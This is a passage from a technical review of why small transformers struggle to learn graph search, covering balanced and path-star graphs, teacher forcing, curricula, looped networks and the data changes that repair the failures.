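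At this stage, the graph still contains clues unrelated to search. The start is the only node with no arrow leading into it, and every other node has exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain of nodes leading into the start, then more nodes with up to three parents and three children each. These attach preferentially to nodes that already have many arrows, so a few nodes become highly connected.

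### Training on one mix and testing on another

The main comparison used six-layer networks with one attention head per layer and room for 128 tokens. Each network trained on 883 million newly generated problems with up to 41 nodes, and the program removed any that also appeared in the test set. If a graph had several paths to the goal, training used a randomly chosen one as the correct answer, but the tests accepted the first step of any path to the goal.

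The network trained on naive graphs had low accuracy at larger lookaheads, even some that occurred in its training data, such as 5. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naive ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. All three networks had the same training objective, so the differences in accuracy came from the choice of training graphs.

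The naive data included some hard problems. The generator can produce any directed acyclic graph in which no node has more than four parents, so a network that searched perfectly would also have the lowest possible loss on naive graphs. But if long searches are rarely needed, learning to do them barely lowers the loss. Suppose one problem in 10,000 has a lookahead of 5 or more, and a network that cannot look that far guesses between two branches. Learning to search further would lower its average loss by (ln 2)/10,000, or about 0.00007 nats. If lookaheads are instead distributed uniformly from 1 to 20, four problems in five require at least 5 steps, and the same ability lowers the loss by about 0.55 nats.

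Frydenlund (2025) points out in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that the published accuracies come from the best model rather than an average over runs. The balanced result therefore shows what this network can learn from such data, but not how reliably it learns it.

Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. It solved problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but failed on longer ones. A network with the same layers and loss handled lookaheads up to 20 when its training data included them, so the limit near 14 also came from the data.

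They repeated the experiment with each arrow written as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus." Training went much as before, and larger graphs were again harder to learn.

### How six layers search twenty steps

A network that advanced one step per layer could search only six steps. Saparov and colleagues propose that their network instead uses an algorithm they call path-merging. At each node's position, the network stores a set of nodes it has already connected to that node by a path. In the next layer, attention finds a node at the boundary of this set and adds the set stored at that node's position. If both sets cover the same distance, the combined set covers twice that distance. The network does this for all nodes in parallel.

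The sets can grow forwards, by collecting the nodes that a node leads to, or backwards, by collecting the nodes that lead to it. The network trained on lookaheads up to 20 appeared to search backwards from the goal. Saparov and colleagues examined it on 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9 and recorded which nodes along the path copied from which. The middle column of the table shows the pattern they found, and the last column shows the distance that pattern would cover if every node copied everything its source had collected.

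| Layer | Where each node mainly copies from | Steps back covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one step back | 1 |
| 2 | one step back | 2 |
| 3 | two steps back | 4 |
| 4 | four steps back | 8 |

For example, a path might run eight steps from A to I. In the first layer, the position for I copies H, which is next to it in the list of arrows, while a position for H copies G. In the second layer, I copies from H and so reaches G. The other nodes also reach two steps back, so G reaches E. In the third layer, I copies from G and reaches E, while E reaches A. In the fourth layer, I copies from E and reaches A.

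If the lookahead doubled at every layer, six layers would cover 32 steps, more than any graph of 41 nodes requires. The construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* guarantees a lookahead of only 1 + 2<sup>*k*−3</sup> steps for *k* layers, or nine steps for six, but a trained network may exceed that.

### Finding the algorithm in the trained network

To test whether the network really works this way, Saparov and colleagues interfered with its computation on individual problems:

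1. They ran the network on a problem and recorded all its attention weights.
2. In the last layer, they set one attention weight at a time to zero or to a large value. They marked the weight as important if the network's score for its answer fell by more than a threshold.
3. They did the same in earlier layers, and marked a weight if changing it affected either the answer or an important weight in the last layer.
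4. For each important weight, they looked for the information it depended on. They replaced a node's number with an unused one, or blanked out one position's embedding, and checked whether the attention score changed.
5. Starting from the first layer, they kept an attention operation only if the information it depended on could have arrived through earlier operations. They then dropped any that did not lead to the answer.

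This leaves a diagram of how information moved from the problem to the answer. They counted a problem as explained by path-merging if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node to the final position. They applied the method to 2,000 test problems, 100 for each lookahead, and path-merging explained almost all of them.

The method found no path-merging in a network with random weights. This control matters because a network has thousands of attention weights, so a loose enough method could find a chain of merges among them by chance.

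Unlike a probe, these interventions show that the network uses the information, but they don't rule out the network using other methods too. The analysis discards attention operations that are neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal, and Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may also use heuristics on some problems.

Many merges also covered less distance than they could have. The network had more layers than it needed, so training did not require it to merge the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could not handle much larger ones. In that network, some layers seemed to search backwards and others forwards, and the researchers suspect that the direction depends on the random starting weights. Path-merging is a general procedure, but the size of the problems the network could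 solve with it depended on the training data.

### Larger graphs

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of increasing size, with 14 random seeds for each size. They counted a run as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5% after 236 million problems. The share of successful runs became very small as the maximum graph size increased. Frydenlund puts it below 20% for graphs of more than 40 nodes. The lowest test loss among the 14 runs also rose with graph size, at an increasing rate.

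These runs used about a quarter as many problems as the main comparison, but in batches of 256 instead of 1,024, so both had roughly 900,000 updates. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with larger batches or more training time.

Larger networks did not help either. Saparov and colleagues fixed the maximum size of the graphs at 31 nodes and varied the width of the network, with four seeds per size. The loss fell more quickly to a plateau of about 1 nat in wider networks, but width made no clear difference to how much training they needed to get past it. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to an even guess among about 2.7 options, which would fit a network that has found the neighbours of the start but cannot identify which one leads to the goal.

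Saparov and colleagues claim in the abstract that increasing model scale will not lead to robust search abilities. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because all the networks were small and varied in width rather than depth. They acknowledge in their conclusion that much larger models might still acquire the ability.

### Writing out the search

A network that can write intermediate steps does not need to complete the whole search before its first output. Saparov and colleagues tested this with depth-first search, which follows one route to its end, then backtracks to try another. In the Alice example, the search might visit "mammal", "has fur" and "sheds", then backtrack to "mammal" and visit "warm-blooded". The network received the graph and the nodes visited so far, and had to predict the next node.

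Three layers were enough to learn this task at every graph size tested, but larger graphs made learning harder. With graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks learned from fewer examples, but total computation increased because each example required more of it.

One change to the data helped the network backtrack over longer distances more reliably. After a long dead end, the search may have to return to a node far back in the list of visited nodes, which rarely happens in random graphs. Saparov and colleagues inserted blank tokens at random between the visited nodes, so the network saw those nodes at more varied positions. This padding did not make larger graphs easier, since the scaling experiments had already included all backtracking distances in equal proportion.

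They also used a method called selection-inference, which divides each search step in two. The network first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names one of those children. It did well on selection but poorly on naming a child in large graphs. Increasing the width did not help with graphs of up to 45 nodes.

This failure occurs even though naming a child requires no lookahead. The network only has to find an arrow that leaves the selected node and ends at an unvisited one, so larger graphs must be difficult for some reason other than the length of the search. Perhaps networks struggle to learn how to find the right arrow in a long, randomly ordered list.

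The architecture allows such a lookup. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* proves that a two-layer transformer can perform depth-first search with a width that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. A one-layer transformer would need a size that grows with the square of that number. The paper also proves that gradient training on suitably chosen search traces can teach an idealised two-layer network to perform this search, including on new graphs. Saparov and colleagues used three and four layers, so depth alone cannot explain their results.

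### A single answer and no causal mask

Unlike an ordinary language model, the network in the main experiments is trained to predict only one token, after reading the entire problem, so the arrows contribute nothing to the loss. It also has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. Saparov and colleagues removed the mask because the arrows come in random order, and processing a node may require information from later in the list.

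The experiments therefore test cross-entropy training, which maximises the log-probability of the correct answer, on one step of a path. Teacher forcing does not apply to the main task because there are no earlier answer tokens to supply. It could matter for a model that learns to write whole paths, as in path-star experiments with decoder models.

In an appendix, Saparov and colleagues repeated the scaling experiments with decoder-only networks, which do have a causal mask. These networks used rotary position embeddings, a common way for current language models to represent token order. They had the same difficulty with larger graphs, and making the networks bigger did not help. This check used only two seeds per setting and did not repeat the comparison between naive, star and balanced graphs, so the evidence that the choice of graphs matters so much comes from networks without a mask.

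### Data, architecture or optimisation

The data clearly caused the failure on naive graphs, since a different mix fixed it. It is harder to explain why larger graphs remain difficult when the mix is balanced. The program supplied new examples throughout training, so the networks did not run out of data. However, the balanced mix is only the best of three, and another might work better, such as one with more easy problems than hard ones, as in the iGSM training data.

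Researchers also disagree about why balanced graphs work. Saparov and colleagues designed them to make shortcuts useless. Frydenlund argues that they also break the task into parts, because a network trained on short searches learns steps it can reuse in longer ones. The star data also included short searches, but the network trained on it did less well on naive graphs, so a range of lengths is not enough. One could separate the two explanations by training a network on balanced graphs that all have the same long lookahead. These graphs would still make shortcuts useless but would include no short searches.

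The number of layers is an unlikely cause of the scaling limit. With path-merging, eight layers could cover up to 128 steps, while a balanced graph of 41 nodes requires at most 20. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that graphs too large for a network's depth can push it towards a heuristic, but these graphs were well below that limit.

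The variation between seeds suggests that the failures come from optimisation. At sizes where only some runs succeed, all runs share the same network, data and objective, so none of these makes success impossible. The plateau in the loss suggests that many runs get stuck before they learn to search. At sizes where every run fails, the experiments cannot show whether success is impossible or just very unlikely.

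The choice of optimiser probably does not explain these failures. Saparov and colleagues used Sophia, which estimates the curvature of the loss, while Frydenlund used the more common Adam on decoder networks and star-shaped graphs. In both studies, training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and results varied greatly between seeds.

The data and the objective may still contribute to poor optimisation, because both affect how easily gradient descent finds a solution. The network gets little guidance from a single correct answer per graph, and a loss that also rewarded intermediate results might shorten the plateau. Saparov and colleagues did not try another objective on the same graphs, so their study cannot show how much the objective contributes to the scaling limit.

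They conclude that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training. Frydenlund warns against drawing such conclusions about search in general from these tasks. The nodes are arbitrary numbers, and he suspects that meaningful relationships between them would make a graph much easier to reconstruct.

### Curricula and looped networks

Saparov and colleagues suggest two possible remedies. One is a curriculum, which presents easier examples before harder ones. The other is a looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can become deeper without more weights, even after training.

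*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) combines the two on a related task, in which a network recalls chains of facts instead of searching a graph in the prompt. The curriculum gradually lengthened the chains. The networks took a long time to learn short chains, then progressed quickly to much longer ones. After a network had learned chains of 20 facts, as few as 50 updates on chains of 21 could bring its accuracy on them above 90%. This fits the idea that learning the basic step is the hardest part. Networks trained with more loops generally learned longer chains, although those with seven and eight loops both stopped at 16.

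Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied whether extra loops after training let a network solve harder problems in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*. Their network determines which pairs of nodes in an undirected graph are connected. Each loop triples the distance over which information travels, so *t* loops cover 3<sup>*t*</sup> steps. They trained a network with three loops on graphs of separate four-node paths. With six loops, the same weights identified every connection correctly in a graph of two separate 16-node paths.

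The network missed some connections when run with fewer loops than in training, and reported false ones when run with more. This happens because training fits the rule to a fixed number of loops. Information may not have spread fully through each part of a graph by the last loop, and the learned rule reduces the resulting error by pulling all pairs slightly towards the same value. Each further loop repeats this pull, until the network can no longer distinguish connected pairs from unconnected ones. On random graphs of 128 nodes, networks trained with more loops tolerated a wider range of loop counts at test time.

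The looped network could therefore solve harder graphs without new training data, unlike the network of Saparov and colleagues, which stopped at 14. But the loops do not explain all of its success, because its task was also much easier to learn in other respects. It received the graph as a matrix instead of a shuffled list, so it did not have to learn to look up arrows. Its loss was the squared error over all pairs of nodes, which provides far more guidance than a single answer.

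*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a curriculum for networks that explore a hidden tree. Training starts with trees of depth 1 and moves to depth 2 once the network succeeds often enough, and the paper proves that the trained network can also search deeper trees. The training uses rewards rather than next-token prediction, so both the objective and the order of examples change. Training the original network with its original loss on a curriculum of balanced graphs would show whether the order of examples is enough to extend learned search to larger graphs.

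## Path-star graphs: a failure blamed on the objective and repaired through the data

The graph-search networks only had to name the next node on a path. A language model would usually write the whole path, and next-token training gives it the true earlier nodes while it learns to predict each later one. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this help can ruin what the network learns. They designed a search task that networks solve easily when they write the path backwards. Networks trained to write it forwards only guessed, and Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the training objective. Frydenlund later kept the same objective but changed the training data, and small networks learned to solve the forward version.

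### A graph with twelve arms

Each problem is a path-star graph like those of Saparov and colleagues. Arms of equal length extend from the start, and the goal is at the end of one arm. The arrows are again listed in random order and the nodes are numbered at random, but the network now has to write every node on the path from the start to the goal.

In an example that Frydenlund uses, the start is 29 and the goal is 2. Twelve arms leave the start, each with four more nodes, so the graph has 49 nodes and 48 arrows. Four of the arms are:

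- 29 → 12 → 6 → 59 → 2
- 29 → 46 → 55 → 23 → 52
- 29 → 25 → 26 → 47 → 9
- 29 → 17 → 38 → 58 → 34

The correct answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. A network could find it by following all twelve arms outwards until one reached 2, but working backwards is easier. Only one arrow leads to 2, and it comes from 59. Only one leads to 59, from 6, and only one leads to 6, from 12. These three lookups identify the correct arm, and the network can then write the path forwards.

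### The shortcut through the revealed nodes

Teacher forcing supplies most of this path as input. The table shows what the network receives after the graph and the question, and what it has to predict.

| True nodes supplied | Next node to predict | Arrows leaving the last supplied node |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 12 | twelve |
| 29, 12 | 6 | one |
| 29, 12, 6 | 59 | one |
| 29, 12, 6, 59 | 2 | one |

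For the last three predictions, the network can look up the single arrow that leaves the node it has just received, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Here, the cues are the true earlier nodes.

The shortcut does not help with the first prediction, because twelve arrows leave 29. A network that uses the shortcut and spreads its probability evenly over the twelve neighbours has an average loss of

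$$\frac{\ln 12 + 0 + 0 + 0}{4} \approx \frac{2.48}{4} \approx 0.62 \text{ nats per node}$$

With the true earlier nodes as input, this network would predict 77% of nodes correctly. When it generates a path by itself, it picks an arm at random and follows it perfectly to the end, so it reaches the goal once in 12 attempts on average.

The general procedure, working backwards from the goal, would give zero loss on all four nodes, so its loss on every graph would be ln 12 lower than the loss from this behaviour. In the addition example, by contrast, the second number was always 0, so copying and adding gave the same loss. The question here is why training does not find the general procedure even though its loss is lower.

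More graphs would not expose the shortcut either, because looking up the next arrow gives the right answer on every graph where the network is given a correct node to start from. Unlike the shortcuts in earlier examples, this one fails even on new graphs from the training generator when the network has to choose the first node itself.

### The first node without useful supervision

The network could have learned to work backwards from the goal by predicting the later nodes. Node 59 is one lookup from the goal, 6 is two and 12 is three, so they form a series of increasingly hard exercises. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the network learns the shortcut first because it is so simple. The later nodes then have almost no loss left, so they contribute almost nothing to further training. The network must learn the whole backward search from the first node alone, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call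 the indecipherable token.

They support this with a proposition about search. Suppose that a procedure consists of *l* steps and that the learner has to choose each step from a set *C* of candidates. One candidate might output the token one place before a given node in the list of arrows, and another might output the token two places before it. If any step is wrong, the search continues from an arbitrary node and the final answer is almost certainly wrong. A procedure with all but one step correct therefore scores no better than one with every step wrong, and the learner gets no sign that it is close. Under these conditions, the proposition puts the learning time at

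$$\Omega\big(|C|^{\,l}\big)$$

which means that it grows at least in proportion to the number of possible combinations. With ten candidates, there are 1,000 combinations for three steps and 10<sup>19</sup> for 19 steps.

The proposition assumes that none of several exceptions applies:

- Earlier training may have taught the network the task step by step, or given it a bias towards using the same step throughout. With that bias, it only has to try the |*C*| candidates once each.
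- The training set may be large enough for the network to memorise every graph, or every order in which the arrows can appear.
- The path may be so short that few combinations exist. On a path of three nodes, the middle node is simply the one before the goal.

The first exception nearly covers the path-star task, since every step is the same lookup. Transformers can also combine many lookups in parallel, as in path-merging, and Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that such a solution could make the task learnable. The networks of Saparov and colleagues learned long searches from one correct node per graph. The proposition therefore explains how learning from the first node could be hard, but does not prove that transformers cannot do it. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their overall case as conceptual and empirical, not a formal proof.

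### Three networks at chance

They tested the argument on three networks. GPT-Mini is a 12-layer transformer of width 384 that they trained from scratch. GPT-2 large has 36 layers and was already pretrained on ordinary text. Mamba, also trained from scratch, is a recurrent network without attention, so the transformer architecture could not explain a failure there.

Each experiment used 200,000 graphs, all with the same number of arms and the same arm length, and drew node numbers from 0 to 99. The test graphs came from the same generator. The networks trained until they got every training graph right, and those that took less compute to train continued for up to 500 passes through the data, in case they learned a general procedure late.

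The table shows the percentage of new graphs on which each network wrote the whole path correctly. Arm lengths include the start node. The rows for reversed paths and teacherless training show results for the two repairs Bachmann and Nagarajan tried.

| Network | Training | 2 arms of 5 | 2 arms of 20 | 5 arms of 5 | 10 arms of 5 | 20 arms of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of arm | | 50 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
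| GPT-Mini | Next-token, forwards | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| | Next-token, reversed | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| | Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 large | Next-token, forwards | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| | Next-token, reversed | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| | Teacherless | 99.9 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Mamba | Next-token, forwards | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
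| | Next-token, reversed | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| | Teacherless | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With up to ten arms, networks given ordinary next-token training had an accuracy very close to 1/*d* on new graphs, where *d* is the number of arms. They got the training graphs right but could only guess on new ones, so they must have memorised the first node for each training graph.

The failure is more striking on the smallest graphs. A graph with two arms of five nodes has eight arrows, which can appear in 40,320 orders. A training set of 200,000 graphs covers nearly all of these orders, so according to Bachmann and Nagarajan, a network could have memorised where to find the answer for each one, but the networks did not learn even this inferior solution.

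To check for the shortcut, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a random neighbour of the start in place of the correct first node. In the twelve-arm example, they would supply 29 and 46 while the goal was still 2, and a network that relied on the shortcut would continue with 55, 23 and 52. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed the wrong arm to its end in 96% to 100% of cases. When GPT-Mini received the correct first node, it wrote the rest of the path almost without error, even on arms of 40 nodes. The networks therefore fail at choosing the first node, rather than through small errors that accumulate along the path.

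The results for 20 arms are poor evidence about the shortcut. All three networks scored 0% on the shortcut test there, because they had trouble fitting even the training data. The 3.5% for GPT-2 large is hard to reconcile with its 0% on that test, since writing a whole path requires following arrows.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node, which left no later nodes for the shortcut to exploit. It still scored at chance. This rules out the explanation that the first node is easy to learn but the shortcut drives the network into a state from which it cannot recover. The shortcut apparently harms training by removing the supervision from the later nodes, which leaves the network with a task it cannot learn.

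### Reversed paths and teacherless training

The first repair keeps the objective and reverses the answer, so the network writes 2, 59, 6, 12, 29. Only one arrow leads to each node on the way back, so each step takes a single lookup. GPT-Mini and Mamba, which had been guessing, solved nearly every graph with up to ten arms. The networks can therefore represent the backward search and learn it by gradient descent. But reversal removes the difficulty under study, because the network no longer has to search before it starts writing.

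The second repair keeps the graphs and the forward answers but changes the objective. In teacherless training, which Bachmann and Nagarajan took from work on faster text generation, a dummy token replaces each true earlier node in the input. With no true earlier node to look up, the network cannot use the shortcut and must predict the whole path from the graph and the question. It receives the same dummy tokens when it generates an answer.

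With teacherless training, GPT-2 large solved graphs with up to ten arms of five nodes, and 98.8% of those with two arms of ten nodes. The data and the network were the same as before, so the objective mattered. The evidence from models trained from scratch is much weaker. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graphs and Mamba solved none. In most of the failed cases, the network could not even fit the training data.

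On graphs with five arms, GPT-2 large learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it was working backwards from the goal. Each node required one more lookup than the node after it, and the network could not avoid these lookups by reading the answer from its input.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a similar pattern in three-digit addition, where the leading digits of a sum depend on carries from later ones. GPT-Mini learned from fewer examples with teacherless training than with ordinary training, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse. They expect the same failure wherever early text depends on what comes later. For instance, a novelist may need to settle a character's backstory before writing the conflict it explains. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

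### The order of the arrows

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, first confirmed the failure. A six-layer decoder trained on two million graphs with arms of five nodes failed in all 11 runs, whether the graphs had two, three, four or five arms. It also failed when it had to predict only the first node.

The shuffled arrows accounted for a large part of the difficulty. When the program shuffled the arms but kept each arm's arrows together in order, every run with two arms succeeded, as did about a third of those with three. When the question also came before the graph, every run succeeded at all four sizes. With the arms intact, however, the first node of the correct arm is always the same number of places before the goal, so the network can find it by position, and these results do not show that it can search. With shuffled arrows, the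 decoder failed even when the question came first.

A decoder has particular trouble with shuffled arrows because each position can only use information from earlier ones. If the arrow from 12 to 6 comes before the one from 6 to 59, the network can use information about the first arrow when it processes the second. If they come in the opposite order, it needs a different rule to join them. Frydenlund proved that a decoder can represent a solution by writing one in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers. That solution is complicated, and training did not produce it.

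An encoder-decoder network avoids part of this problem because it reads the graph and the question without a causal mask, then writes the path in the usual way. With ordinary teacher forcing, it still failed on shuffled arrows. Frydenlund suspected that it was fitting accidental features of each graph, because the training set almost never contained the same graph with two different goals. He added a second copy of each graph, with a new goal, to the same batch. One of 11 runs then succeeded on graphs with two arms, and three of 11 on graphs with three. With two added copies, five of 11 runs succeeded on three arms. Most runs still failed, but the successful ones used the next-token loss on the path and had all the arrows shuffled.

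A deeper encoder-only network succeeded in nearly every run at all four sizes. It was trained to predict randomly hidden nodes of the path, so both the architecture and the objective were different. The result shows that the graphs contain enough information to learn from, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Adding shorter searches to the data

In 2025, Frydenlund returned to the decoder and trained a very small one, with eight layers of width 64. Each run used up to 100 million newly generated graphs instead of a fixed training set. The question came before the graph in the input, and there were only as many node numbers as nodes. A run counted as a success if the network wrote more than 95% of paths correctly, and most settings had five runs with different random seeds.

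With these changes alone, none of the 40 runs succeeded on graphs with two to five arms of five or seven nodes. All the later repairs used the same settings, so they can be compared fairly with this baseline.

Frydenlund calls the underlying problem supervision adulteration. The later nodes of the path should help to teach the search, but the true nodes in the input turn them into practice at looking up single arrows. He tried several ways to give the network useful practice again:

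- **Varied goals.** The goal can be any node on an arm, not just its end. If the goal is 6, the network can find the first node, 12, with one lookup. If the goal is 59, it needs two.
- **Varied lengths.** The training graphs have arms of different lengths, so some of them require only short searches.
- **Split trees.** The arm that contains the goal branches along the way, and the network must write the branch without the goal first. Suppose that 12 leads to both 6 and 59, that 6 is a dead end and that 59 leads to the goal, 2. The answer is still 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. To choose 6 after 12, the network has to notice that the other branch reaches the goal, and no arrow then leads from 6 to 59. About 10% of the training graphs remain ordinary path-star graphs.
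- **Masking.** Blank tokens replace some of the true earlier nodes. If the training hides 12 and 6, the network can find 59 by looking back one step from the goal.

He also tested a change that adds no shorter searches. The program kept each arm's arrows in order but mixed them with arrows from other arms, so the arrow from 12 to 6 always came before the one from 6 to 59, with any number of unrelated arrows in between. This removes the need for two joining rules without letting the network find the first node by counting positions.

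The table adds up the successful runs over graphs with two, three, four and five arms, with five runs for each.

| Training | Arms of 5 nodes | Arms of 7 nodes | Arms of 9 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | not tried |
| Arrows of each arm in order | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| Varied goals | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | not tried |
| Varied lengths, up to the number shown | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
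| Split trees | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Random masking | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

On the smallest graphs, the unchanged training never succeeded, while all five changes produced frequent success. This difference is far larger than chance variation between seeds could explain.

Memorisation is not a plausible explanation either. The smallest graphs have nine nodes, and Frydenlund's formula gives only about 726,000 combinations of graph and goal, so the networks probably saw most of them during training. But the unrepaired networks saw them too and still failed. Graphs with five arms of five nodes allow more than 10<sup>20</sup> combinations, and the repairs worked on many of those.

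The success depends on the other settings as well as on the varied goals or branching arms. Frydenlund repeated the experiment with varied goals under settings close to the original ones: a fixed set of a million graphs, 100 possible node numbers, and the question after the graph. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 under the new settings. No runs succeeded under the new settings without varied goals, so varied goals and the new settings work much better together than either does alone. Frydenlund suggests that this is why another group reported that varied goals did not help.

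None of the repairs kept working as the arms became longer. With split trees, the network succeeded in every run on arms of 5 nodes, in 4 of 20 on arms of 9, and in none on arms of 12. More training might improve some of these figures. On arms of 7 nodes, all 20 split-tree runs ended more than 10 percentage points above chance, although only 12 passed 95%. Graphs with more arms were also usually harder, even though the backward search takes the same number of lookups.

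### Whether the task is still the same

Reversed paths and intact arms make the problem trivial by letting the network answer without a search, so these repairs prove little about next-token training. Varied goals and split trees, by contrast, change only the training graphs. The test still uses ordinary path-star graphs with shuffled arrows and a goal at the end of an arm, so the network still has to find the first node of the correct arm before it writes anything.

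The varied-length tests are a little easier because they include shorter arms. If lengths from two to five are equally common, a network can pass the 95% mark while getting up to 20% of the five-node arms wrong. A network that guessed on those arms would still fail, since even in a graph with only two arms it would get half of them wrong.

Bachmann and Nagarajan gave every graph in an experiment the same shape so that unfamiliar path lengths could not explain the networks' failure. But this design also removed all the shorter searches from the training data, and their absence contributed to the failure.

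Masking is harder to classify. Frydenlund counts it as standard next-token training because researchers have long used it to reduce overfitting. Under the definition used here, though, it changes the objective. It leaves the graphs and answers unchanged but hides some nodes as inputs while keeping them as targets. Editing the training text could not do this. In ordinary training, each node of the answer is first a target and then an input for later predictions, so if the program wrote blanks into the answer, the network would also learn to output blanks. Teacherless training hides every node of the answer in the same way.

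The evidence that changing the data alone can repair the failure therefore comes from varied goals, varied lengths, split trees and ordered arrows. This evidence refutes the claim that next-token training cannot teach a network to find a later node before it writes an earlier one, but not the narrower claim that next-token training fails on the original data while another objective can succeed, which Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated for GPT-2 large.

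### Why shorter searches matter more than the shortcut

The shortcut alone does not explain the failure. Networks still fail when trained on the first node alone, which leaves nothing for the shortcut to exploit. They succeed when goals or lengths vary, even though the shortcut still works just as well on every node after the first.

The proposition about exponential search may explain why shorter searches help. With ten candidates for each step, a learner that sees only the result of three steps may have to try 1,000 combinations. If the data also include searches of one and two steps, the learner can find one step at a time and needs only about 30 attempts. For 19 steps, the number falls from 10<sup>19</sup> to 190. Gradient descent benefits in a similar way if learning each step lowers the loss by itself, although it does not try candidates one by one.

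The same idea accounts for teacherless training and masking, which both restore the intermediate exercises that the shortcut had spoiled. It also fits the success of balanced graphs, which mix short and long searches. Frydenlund's failed runs with a varying number of arms support it too. Varying the arms makes the data more diverse without adding shorter searches, and none of the 15 runs succeeded.

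On this reading, the two accounts agree on more than their conclusions suggest. When every training graph has arms of the same length and every goal is at the end of an arm, only the later nodes of the path provide shorter searches. The shortcut does harm because it makes those nodes useless for learning to search, so it is harmless if the data provide shorter searches elsewhere.

Frydenlund goes further and concludes that breaking the search into subtasks is necessary, but his own results do not quite support this. When the arrows of each arm came in order, 18 of 20 runs succeeded on the smallest graphs, although the data contained no shorter searches and the shortcut was still available. Evidently, making each step easier to learn can be enough when there are few steps. He also acknowledges that he cannot explain why the network needs subtasks and has no precise definition of one, which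 makes it easy to find subtasks in any method that works.

Frydenlund has better evidence that the difficulty is not the choice between arms. In one experiment, the network had to list each arm's first node with that arm's end before writing the path. It learned to write the correct first nodes but guessed the matching ends, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. Each arm has only one end, so the network had no decision to make, and following a single arm through a shuffled list was already too hard. He concludes that planning is not the core difficulty, and he doubts that similar failures will be common in natural text.

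Frydenlund's repairs do not settle whether next-token training is a good way to learn such searches. Bachmann and Nagarajan anticipated that special data might make the task learnable, but argued that next-token training could still be less efficient than predicting several tokens at once. The failures on longer arms are consistent with that argument. Frydenlund also found that a loss over several future nodes worked on unchanged graphs with arms of 12 nodes, where split trees never succeeded.

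## Which worked steps the training text contains

Frydenlund fixed the path-star failure by changing the graphs. An experimenter can also keep the problems and change the training text between the question and the answer. That text can omit the steps or include a short solution, a long one, one with mistakes, or a hint about where the solution is heading. Accuracy can go from chance to nearly perfect within each of these comparisons, even though the objective stays the same except for one skipped token in the hint comparison.

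### Arithmetic with no written steps

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer network like the one used for iGSM, but had it answer immediately. Each problem is a chain of additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as *a* = 6 + 2, *b* = *a* − 3, *c* = 4 + *b*, followed by a request for *c*. Each equation after the first combines a new number with the variable from the previous equation. The training chains had up to five equations.

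When the equations always came in the order of calculation, the network solved every test problem of the lengths it was trained on. It also solved 99% of problems with six equations and nearly 90% of those with seven. To see how, Lin and colleagues changed one number in a problem and copied activations from the changed run into the original one, a small region at a time. The regions that affected the answer were at the ends of the equations, and later equations mattered in later layers. The network apparently computes each intermediate value where its equation ends and passes it on. In another test, they limited how far back each position could attend. With a limit of six tokens, the length of one equation, the network could no longer solve the problems. Its accuracy recovered quickly once it could reach the preceding result.

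They then trained the same architecture on text with the equations shuffled, and it did much worse, getting 37% to 43% of five-equation problems right, depending on the order of the equations in the test. Most of its errors came from problems that subtract a variable, as in *b* = 3 − *a*. The shares in the table follow from the generator, which subtracts the variable in a quarter of the equations after the first. The accuracies are for the network trained on shuffled equations, and all figures are percentages.

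| Equations that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of five-equation problems | 31.6 | 42.2 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy, equations in order | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Accuracy, equations in random order | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

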